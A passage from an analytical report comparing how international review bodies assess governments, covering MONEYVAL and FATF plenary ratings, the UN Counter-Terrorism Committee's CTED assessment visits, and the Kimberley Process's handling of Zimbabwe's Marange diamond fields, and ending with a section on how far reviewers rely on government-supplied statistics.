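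Those seven show that members did not simply grant whatever a country wanted. Still, all three disputes that the full plenary debated at this meeting ended in the country's favour. One meeting of a regional body can't establish that plenaries are generally lenient, let alone that the FATF's own plenary is. That would take a count of draft and final ratings over many meetings, and the published reports contain only the final ratings.

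Levi, Reuter and Halliday's complaint about missing data applies here too. If no measurement could show that Estonia's use of financial intelligence was moderate rather than substantial, the rating is a matter of judgement, and it's hard to tell a lenient judgement from a correct one.

### How much protection do the assessors have?

The consensus rule ought to work against leniency, because a few determined delegations could block changes to a draft. In Estonia's case, the United Kingdom objected on the basis of the FATF's own definitions and the rating still rose, which suggests that one delegation is not enough. In Monaco's case, no delegation is on record as objecting. The rule protects assessors only if several governments are willing to argue publicly against another government's interests, and a government with no stake in the outcome has little reason to do so.

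The chair's role is another weakness, because the chair judges whether the plenary has reached consensus. The chair in December 2022 came from Poland, whose delegation supported all three of the upgrades that the plenary debated. MONEYVAL's current rules require chairs to step aside when the plenary discusses their own country's report or when they have another conflict of interest. It is less clear whether this applies to a chair whose delegation has only taken a side in the debate. With fifteen delegations against one on Estonia, another chair would probably have reached the same conclusion, but the choice of chair could matter on a closer question.

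The demand for consistency helps assessors somewhat, because they can appeal to earlier decisions and the FATF's staff are there to remind delegations of them. In Monaco's case, MONEYVAL's secretariat thought the criminal-law question was significant for comparing countries and planned to raise it with the FATF. But countries can also appeal to precedent, as Estonia did with its three comparisons. A generous rating for one country helps the next argue for similar treatment, so delegations that expect a review soon may benefit from another country's upgrade even if that country never supports them in return.

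After any report in the global network is adopted, the FATF's 2024 procedures give members, observers and regional bodies two weeks to raise serious problems with its quality or consistency. At least two of them, not counting the country under review, must raise the same specific concern, and at least one must have taken part in adopting the report. If the co-chairs and the working group agree that the problem is serious enough, the case goes to the FATF plenary. A regional body can't publish its report until the matter is resolved. This gives the FATF some control over regional bodies whose members are too lenient with one another.

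The procedures, however, reserve this process for "highly exceptional" situations, such as ratings that are clearly inappropriate and don't fit the analysis. Estonia's report also had to pass a review of this kind, and MONEYVAL published it on 25 January 2023, seven weeks after adopting it, with the substantial rating intact. The amendments probably helped by changing "major improvements" to "moderate improvements", which matched the rating. Any reviewer could have pointed out that the original wording contradicted a substantial rating.

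## How did UN counter-terrorism assessments move beyond states' own reports?

At first, the UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) monitored states mainly through their own reports. Resolution 1373 called on every government to report the steps it had taken, and the CTC reviewed the reports and discussed them with the governments. Today the CTC's permanent staff, CTED, also keep their own assessment of every UN member state and visit some member states. The staff write the findings, but the Security Council members on the CTC can change them.

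### From reports to visits

By April 2003, all UN member states except São Tomé and Príncipe, Swaziland and Vanuatu had sent a first report, according to UN News' *Security Council calls on UN Member States to submit counter-terrorism reports* (2003). By the end of 2004, all 191 had done so.

Many states fell behind on their follow-up reports. In April 2003, 51 were late with one, and by 30 June 2004, 71 had missed a deadline, as UN Press reported. The CTC had by then received 160 second reports, 116 third reports and 40 fourth reports. Timing explains only part of that decline, since states filed the reports in sequence. In December 2004, the CTC's chairman sent the Security Council a list of the states that were behind.

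Even when a state reported on time, the experts of the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC) could not be sure how its laws worked in practice. The committee's *Framework Document for CTC Visits to States* (2005) gave this as a reason for visiting. The experts were to check that they had understood the reports and interpreted the laws correctly, so that they would not judge countries "in a purely theoretical and distant way".

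The Security Council had created CTED in March 2004 to support this monitoring, and Javier Rupérez, a Spanish ambassador, became its executive director that June. The International Peace Institute (2012) reported that CTED had about 40 experts in fields such as legislative drafting, terrorist financing, border control and policing, and a budget of roughly $8 million a year. But Millar (2017), in *Mission Critical or Mission Creep?*, counted up to 40 people, half of them administrative support.

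CTED began visiting states in 2005 and made only a handful of visits that year. The visits covered five areas: anti-terrorism laws, criminal money, law enforcement, cooperation with other countries and border control. After a review in 2008, the CTC introduced further types of visit to reach more countries. By the end of 2019, CTED had made 166 visits to 107 states.

### A file on every state

CTED could never visit every state often, so it also assesses states from its offices in New York. By 2009 it had compiled a preliminary assessment of each of the 192 member states from the state's own information, reports by international organisations and, for the forty or so states it had visited, CTED's reports on those visits.

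The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee drew on these files for a global survey, which it sent to the Security Council with its *Letter dated 3 December 2009* (2009). The survey gave the number of states in each region that had taken a measure adequately, partially or not at all, but did not name them. In East Africa, for instance, seven of the 13 states had set up a financial intelligence unit, but none of the units was operational. Of the four states in the region that CTED had visited, two had no counter-terrorism law yet. The other two had passed one more than five years earlier but reported no investigations or prosecutions, which a count of statutes would not have shown.

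By 2012 CTED was using two documents for each state: the Detailed Implementation Survey and an Overview of Implementation Assessment. These documents help CTED staff choose which weaknesses to focus on during a visit. After the visit, the state returns to the ordinary cycle of desk assessments, in which CTED pays particular attention to whether the state has carried out the recommendations. By the end of 2019 CTED had completed at least one of the two documents for 114 states, and CTED (2021) reported that it had finished desk assessments of all 193 UN member states.

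In 2020 the CTC replaced its framework for visits. The 2005 version covered only resolution 1373, while the new one names six resolutions, including later ones on incitement, foreign fighters and organised crime. The pandemic then stopped almost all travel. According to the CTC's *Conducting hybrid assessment visits to some Member States pro tempore* (2021), the committee had approved visits to 33 states in February 2020, but CTED had reached only Equatorial Guinea and Qatar. For a time CTED held hybrid visits, with some meetings online, and it resumed ordinary visits in April 2022 with one to Bulgaria.

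CTED also moved the survey to a password-protected online portal in January 2021. It kept the main elements of the old survey so its staff could compare new results with earlier ones. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments* presents the portal as a way to simplify the work and keep the analysis current.

CTED's visits have not returned to their old pace. It made 31 in 2018 and 2019, and 39 from the start of 2020 to September 2024, a period more than twice as long. Of those 39, 13 were hybrid visits or the online part of one. By September 2024, CTED had visited 119 states and had assessed the other 74 UN members without visiting them.

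### One assessment, step by step

At the start of each year CTED proposes a list of states to visit, and the CTC decides. CTED then asks each government for its consent through the country's mission to the UN. It also invites experts from other bodies, such as Interpol or the International Civil Aviation Organization, to join the team. In its account of 2018 and 2019, attached to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Letter dated 5 February 2020* (2020), CTED complained that late consent made it hard to arrange agendas and partners and sometimes pushed a visit into the following year. A reluctant government can therefore delay a visit by answering slowly, without having to refuse it.

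CTED's visit to Norway on 19 and 20 June 2025 shows what an assessment visit can involve. The head of CTED's section for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia led the team, which included specialists from the International Maritime Organization and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts follow-up assessment visit to Norway* lists 27 ministries, agencies and other bodies whose officials met the team. They included the police security service, military intelligence, the public prosecutor, customs, the financial supervisor and the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, as well as the ministries of culture and of children and families. The assessors inspected Oslo's port and main airport to see how border, aviation and maritime security worked, and met separately with civil society groups.

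At the end of a visit the team presents its main findings to the government. The remaining steps have fixed deadlines, which the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee sets out in an outline of the process:

- Within two weeks, CTED sends the CTC preliminary findings on the terrorist threat, the state's measures and any help it needs. CTED presents them to the CTC with the visited state in the room.
- Within 45 days of the visit, CTED sends the government a full draft report.
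- The government has 30 days to comment.
- CTED has 15 days to consider the comments and submit the report to the CTC.
- CTC members may amend the draft before they adopt it.

Under this timetable, the CTC would have received the preliminary findings on Norway by 4 July 2025 and the full report by about 18 September. After the report is adopted, a state has 30 days to ask CTED to withhold parts of it from other UN bodies, and nine months to report what it has done about the recommendations.

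The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Updated guidelines for enhancing the Committee's post-visit follow-up* (2018) allow the Committee to adopt a report even if the government concerned sends no response. The government may ask for up to 30 more days to respond.

The 2005 rules allowed about 75 days between the end of a visit and the final draft. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Guidelines of the Counter-Terrorism Committee for post-visit follow-up* (2012) allowed five months, and the 2018 guidelines cut this to three, close to the original schedule. CTED's deadlines now allow about half as much time as the FATF's.

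### What changes when staff do the assessing

Unlike an official on loan to the FATF, a CTED expert does not return to a government job after the assessment. CTED's experts assess many countries over several years and specialise by region, so they can compare a port or a prosecution service with others they have seen. CTED describes its method as fixed, neutral and the same for every state, which is easier with one small staff than with a new team of volunteers for each country.

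But a permanent staff has its own reasons for caution. An FATF assessor may never deal with the country again, whereas CTED will need the same government's consent for its next visit. CTED also helps governments find donors, which works best if those governments trust it. In *Continuity Amid Change*, based on interviews, a survey and workshops with diplomats, UN staff and civil society, Bonnefont, Sarfati and Ipe (2021) describe a "privileged relationship" among CTED, the CTC and the states being assessed. They think it gives CTED access and makes governments more willing to accept the results. It probably also makes blunt findings less likely. Under the CTC's earliest rules, *Procedures for CTC Visits to Member States*, the facts in a report were even supposed to be ones the visited state had agreed to.

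Governments also lose a chance to learn from other countries when they no longer lend the assessors. An official who spends two weeks examining another country's financial police may go home with ideas for their own. With CTED, most of that experience stays with its staff in New York, although they try to pass on good practice.

### A political committee at both ends

CTED's experts are independent of the governments they assess but not of the Security Council. The CTC chooses which states they visit and gives them policy guidance. It can also amend a report, apparently without any equivalent of the FATF's consensus rule, which gives a draft some protection.

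The CTC also gets involved earlier than an FATF plenary. Under the 2018 guidelines, it adopts the preliminary findings, normally at a formal meeting, and these then guide the staff writing the full report. Council members can therefore influence an assessment before a complete draft exists. If a finding is dropped at that stage, the final report may never show that the assessors disagreed.

It is hard to know how often any of this happens. The guidelines let the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which runs aid programmes, hear CTED present its findings, but its representative must leave before the CTC discusses them and decides. The visited government can compare the draft with the adopted text, but it has little reason to complain if the CTC has softened a criticism. When MONEYVAL raised Estonia's rating against the assessors' advice, the minutes recorded the change and who had argued for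 it, but there is no such record when a sentence in a CTED report is softened.

Resolution 1373 binds every state, and a recommendation that the Security Council members on the CTC have adopted carries more weight than the opinion of twenty experts. Without the CTC, CTED's reports would be better protected from politics, but governments could ignore them more easily.

### Uneven depth and missing ratings

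Bonnefont and colleagues criticised CTED for using several types of visit of different lengths, and suggested making comprehensive visits more standard. CTED's comprehensive visit to Bulgaria in 2022 lasted six days, and its follow-up visit to Norway lasted two days. By comparison, MONEYVAL's team spent two weeks in Latvia on money laundering and terrorist financing alone. Bonnefont and colleagues also wanted the CTC to be more open about how it selects countries.

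CTED answers that the Security Council told it to adapt the nature and length of visits to each country's situation. Adapting visits is reasonable for a follow-up, when the assessors already know what they recommended last time. But it is hard to reconcile with CTED's claim to use a uniform method, and it doesn't solve the workload problem. Twenty experts cover 193 countries, or about ten each. Millar counted almost 20 resolutions under which CTED had responsibilities by 2017, and he thought the additional tasks were weakening its core work.

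CTED's reports contain findings and recommendations but no ratings like the FATF's, so readers comparing two reports can't easily tell which state is doing better, or whether a state has improved since CTED's last visit. The global surveys partly made up for this by grouping measures as adequate, partial or absent, but CTED stopped producing them in 2021 because its new mandate no longer called for them.

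The lack of ratings fits the purpose the CTC originally gave the visits. Under the 2005 framework, the experts had to consider a state's means and efforts as well as its shortcomings, and judge whether it needed outside help or could do more with what it had. The FATF makes no such allowances in its ratings. A single grade would suit CTED's approach badly, because a poor state that is trying hard and a rich one that is neglecting its duties might get the same mark.

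Ratings could also make governments less willing to let CTED in. The FATF can give poor ratings because a country that refused an evaluation would face serious consequences. A government that turns down CTED risks much less, so CTED may be getting access partly because it doesn't rate states.

### Delays and follow-up

CTED has also had difficulty meeting the deadlines. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who used to work for CTED and later represented the United Kingdom on the CTC, wrote in the Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* that CTED sometimes finalises reports long after the visit, "if ever". She praised the assessments' consistency and the reports' detail, but thought it unclear how far states review or act on the reports.

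Millar had already called the follow-up "lacking" in 2017 and suggested that the CTC meet visited governments to discuss their progress. CTED responded to such criticism by inviting governments to brief the CTC, and the first briefings took place in December 2019. Return visits like the one to Norway serve the same purpose. But the briefings are a weak test because, as Fink points out, governments can choose which recommendations to discuss.

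In 2021 the Security Council asked CTED to review the effectiveness, timeliness and impact of its own visits and recommendations. When Fink wrote, shortly before the 2025 renewal, CTED had not released that review to the public or even to the wider UN membership. The review might contain good evidence that the visits work, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing it.

### The renewal of December 2025

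The Security Council had a chance to address these complaints when CTED's mandate ran out at the end of 2025, but it changed very little. *Resolution 2810 (2025)*, which the Council adopted unanimously on 29 December, repeats that CTED's core task is neutral, expert assessment and extends the mandate to 5 January 2029 on the terms set in 2021. It introduces no ratings, deadlines or new duties to publish.

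Council members disagreed only about how long to extend the mandate, according to *Counter-Terrorism* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. The United States, which drafts the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions, wanted the mandate to end on 31 March 2028. The other fourteen members wanted the usual four years, and thirteen of them formally objected to the American draft, with Pakistan backing them later. The Council settled on a date in between.

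CTED keeps its permanent staff only as long as the Council renews its mandate, and any of the five permanent members could veto a renewal. The 2021 resolution scheduled an interim review of CTED for December 2023, but the new resolution schedules none, so the Council has no fixed occasion to reconsider how CTED works until the mandate runs out.

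## What does a Kimberley Process review visit do, and what happened over Marange?

Kimberley Process review teams include people from the diamond industry and campaigning organisations as well as government officials, unlike FATF and CTED teams. Their reports contain recommendations but no ratings, and every participating government must agree to any serious consequence. In 2009, a team reported that official bodies in Zimbabwe were running much of the illegal mining and smuggling at the Marange diamond fields. The participants argued for more than two years about what to do, then let exports from Marange resume.

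### Annual reports, visits and missions

By 31 March each year, every participant reports on how it met the scheme's minimum requirements during the previous year. The Working Group on Monitoring reads these reports and the participants' statistics, then summarises its main findings for the plenary. According to the Kimberley Process' *Working Group on Monitoring (WGM)*, the group began in 2003 with six participants, along with the industry's World Diamond Council and two campaigning organisations, Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada.

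A review visit is the scheme's routine inspection of a country. Benson writes in *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, an article for the World Diamond Council, that visits to a country should be no more than five years apart. But the scheme relies on governments to invite the teams, so a government can presumably delay its visit.

A review mission follows credible signs of serious non-compliance. Accounts differ on who decides to send one. Benson says the chair decides, on the working group's recommendation. Merket and Weenink (2023) say in *From laggard to leader?*, their history of the Marange dispute, that the plenary decides, on a recommendation from the chair or the working group. They wrote it for IPIS, a Belgian research institute that belongs to the scheme's civil society coalition. In both accounts, the country under review doesn't initiate the mission.

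A review team normally has five members, or more if it must split up for field trips. Governments, industry and civil society nominate experts each year, and no government or organisation may send more than two to the same visit. Experts must know the scheme's rules and have practical experience of applying them in a country that mines or trades diamonds. The team should include members from all three groups and have a reasonable geographical balance, and the rules encourage participation from the region under review. The leader must have been on a review before and should ideally speak the country's official language.

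The visit usually lasts up to a working week. In a producing country, the team may travel to mines, trading centres and the customs offices that handle diamond exports. It checks whether the government's controls keep conflict diamonds out of shipments from the mine to the export certificate. The country must have designated authorities for imports and exports, and its law must include penalties that deter offenders. Each shipment must travel in a tamper-resistant container. The team must also examine what the country did about any recommendations from an earlier visit.

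The leader sends a draft to the government and the chair of the Kimberley Process, and the final report to the head of the working group. The report should give the opinion of the whole team, whose members are supposed to act as professionals, not as representatives of whoever sent them. The report gives no ratings, so it can't automatically trigger closer monitoring the way poor FATF ratings can. Somebody has to propose a response, and all the governments have to accept it.

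### What agreement is needed for

The consensus rule protects a Kimberley team's findings less than it protects FATF assessors' ratings. At MONEYVAL, a draft rating stands unless the members agree to change it, so a country keeps its bad rating if they can't agree. A Kimberley finding has no consequences unless the participants agree to act on it, and until they do, the country keeps exporting.

Benson defends the consensus rule because the scheme has no legal authority over its participants. He argues that the best way to keep governments committed to a decision is to have them agree to it first. The Kimberley Process (2006), reviewing its first three years, called consensus its most important working principle. It also reported that there were "no entrenched blocs of Participants", which was a fair argument for the rule while it remained true.

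### The rules of 2003, 2006 and 2019

The scheme began in January 2003 without an agreed way to monitor its participants. Campaigners wanted mandatory monitoring, but that October the plenary in Sun City, South Africa, agreed to what JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review* called a "voluntary peer review". The reasoning was that a country under suspicion would ask for a review to clear its name.

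At first this seemed to work. The Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and the neighbouring Republic of Congo volunteered first, and both needed examining. JCK reported a Financial Times estimate that half of the DRC's diamond production was escaping export controls, and many of the stones were said to be passing through the Republic of Congo.

By the time the plenary revised the peer review system in Gaborone in 2006, visits had become its central part. After the revision, they still required the consent of the participant being visited. The three-year review called for all participants and observers to have more systematic access to the documents that peer review produced.

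The present rules on annual reports, visits and missions come from a decision the plenary adopted in New Delhi in 2019. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2019) described the result of three years of talks as "some modest improvements" and doubted that participants would carry them out. It also complained that it had been forced to defend its equal standing with governments and industry. Civil society had been the scheme's harshest critic in the earlier dispute over Marange.

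### The killings of 2008

The Marange fields cover about 80,000 hectares of eastern Zimbabwe, near the border with Mozambique. In 2006, news of an enormous diamond find drew thousands of people there. Unlicensed mining was illegal, but the ruling party, ZANU-PF, declared the fields open to everyone. The miners were supposed to sell to a state trading company, but smugglers paid better, and most of the diamonds left the country through traders in Mozambique and South Africa.

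The government sent in the police that November. According to Merket and Weenink, officers took bribes from miners, formed syndicates with them, and beat or shot some who would not pay. In October 2008 the army moved in, reportedly firing on miners from helicopters. Human Rights Watch investigated the operation and reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people that month.

The smuggling continued under the army. Soldiers took over the syndicates from the police and used more forced and child labour. Zimbabwe was close to bankruptcy, and Merket and Weenink cite research suggesting that the government was buying the loyalty of military leaders with a share of the diamonds. Zimbabwe officially exported only $26.7 million of rough diamonds in 2008, less than in 2005, before the rush.

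### The 2009 review mission

Human Rights Watch published its report at the end of June 2009, and a review mission visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July. The team examined the controls on diamonds and interviewed victims and witnesses. It concluded that Zimbabwe did not meet the scheme's minimum requirements. The team acknowledged in its report that no country can eliminate illegal mining and smuggling, but wrote that in Zimbabwe these were "largely operated and maintained by official entities".

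The report called on Zimbabwe to suspend itself from the scheme for six months, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Zimbabwe* (2009). Few peer reviews make such a blunt finding about a government, and the team reached this one in less than a week, so the method could work well when the team's members were willing to investigate.

The plenary met in Swakopmund, Namibia, in November and could not agree on a suspension. Instead, it put exports from Marange on hold and agreed on a Joint Work Plan with Zimbabwe. Under the plan, the government was to license and train small-scale miners, attract investors, set up lawful places to sell diamonds, and tighten security at storage sites and the border. Soldiers would withdraw in phases, leaving the mines ministry, the police and private security companies in charge.

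Campaigners were disappointed with the plan, which addressed neither human rights abuses nor the militarisation of the fields, according to the report carried by the Resource Centre. The criticism about militarisation was too harsh, given the promised withdrawal, but Merket and Weenink do not mention any investigation of the killings in their summary of the plan. The plan also put the police back in charge, along with others, although the police had committed many of the earlier abuses.

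### The monitor and the arrest of Farai Maguwu

The plan also required a monitor to inspect every shipment from Marange before export and confirm that it could receive a certificate. The Kimberley Process appointed Abbey Chikane, a South African who had been its first chair. He was to have access to all relevant sites at least once a month.

A follow-up mission visited in March 2010. Chikane reported that Zimbabwe had made significant progress. The civil society coalition replied that he was looking mainly at two new joint ventures, Mbada and Canadile, which worked a small part of the fields. It said the security forces were still involved in illegal mining, smuggling and forced labour elsewhere in the fields.

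Both accounts could be true, because they concerned different parts of Marange. A monitor whose main task was to certify shipments would naturally spend his time with the companies that wanted to ship. But diamonds from the rest of the fields could still leave illegally, and a certificate for one company's parcel gave no information about them.

Farai Maguwu, a Zimbabwean researcher and activist, met Chikane to present evidence of alleged abuses by the military. The authorities arrested him shortly afterwards, and he spent a month in prison before his release on bail. The arrest was a warning to anyone else thinking of talking to the monitor. Merket and Weenink don't establish exactly how the authorities learned of the meeting or what was in his evidence.

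### Deadlock and a deal in 2010

Maguwu's case was one of the grievances when the participants met in June 2010. Western governments, supported by civil society, wanted to keep the restrictions on Marange diamonds. African governments, backed by China, India and Russia, opposed any further limits. The meeting ended without agreement.

They reached a compromise the following month in Saint Petersburg, helped by Maguwu's release and by Zimbabwe's urgent need for money. Zimbabwe could hold two supervised auctions. In return, it would allow an audit of its diamond stocks, invite another review mission and accept a local civil society representative, who would assist the monitor and advise on compliance. Seven Zimbabwean organisations then formed a group to fill this role.

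The auctions, in August and September, helped raise Zimbabwe's official diamond exports from $28.9 million in 2009 to $320.2 million in 2010. Some in the trade rejected the deal. The Rapaport trading network urged its more than 10,000 members to boycott the stones, and two European banks refused to finance purchases.

The August mission reported that Mbada and Canadile met the minimum standards, but that soldiers and illegal mining syndicates were still smuggling. The civil society coalition objected that the report failed to document continuing abuses by the police and army. At the November plenary, Zimbabwe said it complied with the scheme and rejected further supervision of its exports. The plenary again reached no decision.

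The Working Group on Monitoring then negotiated a text that would have let the two companies export under continued monitoring. It included a "violence clause", which allowed the Kimberley Process to halt exports if violence resumed. Zimbabwe disliked the clause because it thought the text made stopping exports too easy (JCK, 2011). The outgoing Israeli chair, Boaz Hirsch, knew of no objections made before the deadline, and he declared the agreement ratified on 18 January 2011.

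### The chair's notices

The new chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced on 4 February that the agreement was not in force after all, because Namibia had objected. No one JCK spoke to remembered receiving Namibia's email.

On 19 March Yamba went further and authorised Mbada and Canadile to resume exports at once. He cited a "lack of consensus", although the participants had agreed the restrictions by consensus. He also allowed the companies to sell most of their stockpiles and said exports would continue even if the working group failed to agree on terms. Stéphane Chardon, the EU official who chaired the working group, replied that there was no consensus and that the diamonds could not yet be traded under the scheme. The United States said it would treat them as non-compliant.

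The same thing happened in Kinshasa in June, when most participants supported a new text but the United States, Canada and the European Union objected. On 23 June Yamba issued the text anyway, calling it a "compromise document". Civil society representatives walked out of the meeting in what they called a vote of no confidence. The World Diamond Council told its members not to trade in Marange diamonds until the Kimberley Process reached a decision.

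By this stage, nearly all participants accepted in principle that the two companies should be able to export, JCK reported. They still disagreed about safeguards, specifically what would happen if violence returned and who would protect the local organisations that reported on it.

### November 2011 and after

In November 2011, civil society boycotted the plenary for the first time since the scheme began. The governments decided that compliant operations in Marange could export. Merket and Weenink say the decision did not make exports conditional on further monitoring, although they also report that the monitor kept working into 2012 with a representative of the World Diamond Council.

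Global Witness left the Kimberley Process in December. Its reporting had helped to create the scheme, and it was a founding member of both the civil society coalition and the Working Group on Monitoring. Ian Smillie of Partnership Africa Canada, one of the scheme's founders, had already resigned in June 2009. Martin Rapaport of the World Diamond Council had followed in January 2010, calling the Kimberley Process a "sham".

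The November 2012 plenary lifted the remaining special measures. Zimbabwe exported a record $741 million of rough diamonds that year and joined the Working Group on Monitoring. It chaired the Kimberley Process in 2023.

Later events cast doubt on how much the finding of compliance meant. Neither Mbada nor Canadile had mined before, and both allegedly had links to the security services. In 2013 a Zimbabwean parliamentary inquiry suggested that the state mining company might have been "coerced into accepting" them as partners. In 2016 the government shut down all seven companies then mining at Marange, including Mbada, and accused them of large-scale looting. A dishonestly run company can still meet the Kimberley requirements on certificates and storage, but the alleged looting involved diamonds leaving outside official channels, which the scheme exists to prevent.

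Violence also continued. From 2016, most allegations were against private guards, who reportedly set dogs on people they caught in the fields. In January 2023, Shamiso Mtisi of the Zimbabwe Environmental Law Association told Merket and Weenink that the human rights situation had improved significantly. Maguwu agreed only in part. He still received reports of dog attacks and said nobody was prosecuting the perpetrators.

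### Definition, consensus or politics?

Critics usually blame the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, which covers only rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance armed conflict against legitimate governments. At Marange the killers worked for the government, so the stones did not meet it.

The definition of a conflict diamond explains why the killings never became a ground for expelling Zimbabwe. It also helped those who thought a violence clause fell outside the scheme's purpose. But it doesn't explain why participants didn't suspend Zimbabwe after the 2009 finding that it had failed the minimum requirements because of smuggling and poor controls. They could have done so without classifying any of its stones as conflict diamonds.

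The consensus rule explains that failure better, since it prevented the suspension in November 2009. Once exports were on hold, the rule helped Western governments, because lifting the hold also required agreement. They used this to obtain the supervised auctions and another mission. In June 2011 a majority vote would have freed the exports over their objections. The rule made it hard to change whatever arrangement was in place, but it stopped working when a chair was willing to announce a decision that the participants had not made.

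The participants' political interests may also have mattered. Zimbabwe's supporters had a reasonable case by 2011, when the scheme's own mission had found the two companies compliant and the country badly needed the income. Some also had commercial ties. India has the world's largest diamond-cutting industry, and critics later accused its buyers of taking Marange stones at discounts of 25 to 40%. In another Marange mine, a Chinese company was a partner of a firm linked to Zimbabwe's army. None of this proves why these governments backed Zimbabwe, and African governments may simply have resented Western pressure on a neighbour.

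Western governments weren't neutral either. The US Treasury had imposed sanctions on Zimbabwean targets in July 2008, before the army entered Marange, so Zimbabwe could easily see American objections as part of an earlier dispute.

Politics seems to have decided the result, while the definition of conflict diamonds and the consensus rule determined how governments fought over it. A broader definition would have strengthened the case against Zimbabwe, but its allies could still have blocked a suspension. Majority voting would have helped only if most governments had wanted to be strict, and by 2011 most did not. A better inspection would probably not have changed much, because the reviewers had plainly told participants at the start what was wrong.

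### Attempts to change the definition

The participants have tried several times to widen the 2002 definition of conflict diamonds. *A work in progress* (Benson, 2022) reports that a single objection prevented agreement at the 2019 plenary. A new round of reform began after the 2022 plenary and ended in Dubai in November 2025.

This time African producers supported a change. The text before the Dubai plenary added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. It also covered "systematic or widespread violence", wording the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition had campaigned for over more than eight years, according to its report *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025). At Marange, the text could have covered violence by private guards in recent years, but not violence by police and soldiers from 2006 to 2008.

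The European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected the text because it left out violence by states. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) reports that 30 countries supported it, including every African government present. The EU's diplomatic service said in *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2025) that diamond money must never fund "conflicts of any kind". African producers replied that including state forces would politicise the scheme and infringe their sovereignty. According to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025), the coalition's coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, said that Russia and its allies also opposed including them.

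Many people at the meeting thought the European Union's real target was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Merket, who was there for the coalition, told JCK that it would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The old definition has survived, and Zimbabwe avoided suspension, because governments had conflicting interests and a few of them could stop the rest.

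The participants discussed the question again at a plenary in New Delhi, due to run from 30 November to 4 December 2026. "We need a decision on two words," Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, told the opening session, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. As of 1 December, the participants had still not agreed, and the 2002 definition remained in force.

The review rules have received much less attention. When the Dubai meeting closed, its chair listed digital security for certificates and the future of the permanent secretariat among the year's achievements, but did not list any reform of peer review. VanderLinden's other priorities for New Delhi were the terminology for synthetic diamonds, a final communiqué and money for the secretariat.

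## How far do reviewers depend on what the government tells them?

Reviewers get most of their figures from the government under review, because usually only the authorities know such things as how many people the courts convicted of money laundering or how many carats the licensed mines declared. Reviewers can still test some of what they are told, although their checks work well only for some questions and hardly work for others. Kimberley participants compare the diamond exports a country records with the imports its customers record. FATF assessors question foreign governments and private firms, and CTED's staff can inspect an airport.

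### The government's own evidence

About four months before an FATF visit, the government submits an account of how well its system works. Under the FATF's October 2024 procedures, the account covers every core issue of the 11 Immediate Outcomes and includes statistics and case studies. Two months before the visit, the assessors send their initial findings and a list of further questions. The government has to answer at least six weeks before they arrive.

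A government choosing its own case studies will naturally prefer the ones that went well. It has less freedom with statistics, but these mostly count what officials did. Figures on seizures, for example, show that the police take assets from criminals, but not what share of criminal money the police found, because nobody knows the total.

Countries also count offences differently. The Netherlands records few drug offences partly because its police do not arrest people for having small amounts of cannabis. A reader who saw only the figure might conclude that the country had an unusually small drug problem.

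For Germany's 2010 evaluation, assessors from the International Monetary Fund compared the number of suspicious-transaction reports in five countries. Germany had about 7,000 a year and the United Kingdom about 210,000. The assessors concluded that Germany's rate was low, even after allowing for population and the size of the economy.

But British banks were supposed to report any concern at all, whereas German banks were supposed to look into a suspicion first and report it if it seemed credible. The assessors knew this and thought the German reports were of high quality, but criticised the banks' internal checks for delaying them. Nobody had shown which approach catches more criminals, so the gap between the two totals was weak evidence that Germany was doing worse.

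The number of German reports then more than tripled, from 7,349 in 2008 to 24,054 in 2014. This may well have been a response to the criticism. If so, the evaluation changed what banks did, but the larger number doesn't show that the authorities were finding more laundering.

Sometimes the figures don't exist. Belgium lacked complete records of its legal assistance to other countries, and in 2025 it received a moderate rating for international cooperation. It had received a substantial rating for the same outcome in 2015, according to the FATF's page on that evaluation, *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*. Missing data may not be the only reason for the lower rating, but the FATF's published summary is otherwise quite positive about this area and describes Belgium's support for its foreign counterparts as high-quality.

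Belgium was also largely compliant with Recommendation 33, which requires countries to keep statistics on matters including legal assistance. A country with a gap in its records can therefore lose little in technical compliance but still be unable to prove that its system works.

### The government's view of its own risks

National risk assessments, which FATF assessors use as their starting point, vary a lot in quality. Early ones from Singapore and the United States mainly described methods of laundering, with a case to illustrate each. The American assessment concluded that the country's controls were generally successful, but gave no basis for this. It also had very little on criminal money from abroad, although banks all over the world clear dollar payments through the United States.

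Japan published detailed enforcement figures and treated them as evidence of how criminals launder money, although they really show which cases the police pursued. The United Kingdom and Canada did better because they collected experts' judgements methodically and compared the risks of different sectors.

Assessors criticise poor risk assessments, as they did in Norway in 2014. They can also use other credible sources, and must list in an annex to their report the ones they used to decide what to focus on. But five or six people can't redo a national risk assessment in the few months before a visit. If both the government and outsiders have missed a risk, the assessors will probably miss it too.

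Good preparation may also improve a country's result. The Republic of Agora (2024) published the views of a taskforce on the United Kingdom's next evaluation. Its members broadly agreed that the country's 2018 result was better than could have been expected, and some thought it was better than the country deserved. Officials had worked for months to give the assessors a coherent and persuasive account. This is only an impression, and the preparation may have made real achievements easier to see. But a government without the staff to prepare such an account could do worse with a similar system.

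### Comparing diamond exports and imports

The Kimberley Process has a check that the FATF mostly lacks, because every legal diamond shipment leaves a record in two countries. Participants submit trade figures every quarter and production figures twice a year, and the Working Group on Statistics analyses them.

The KP Civil Society Coalition's guide explains that if one country ships 100,000 carats worth $10 million to another in a year, both countries' statistics should show the same amounts.

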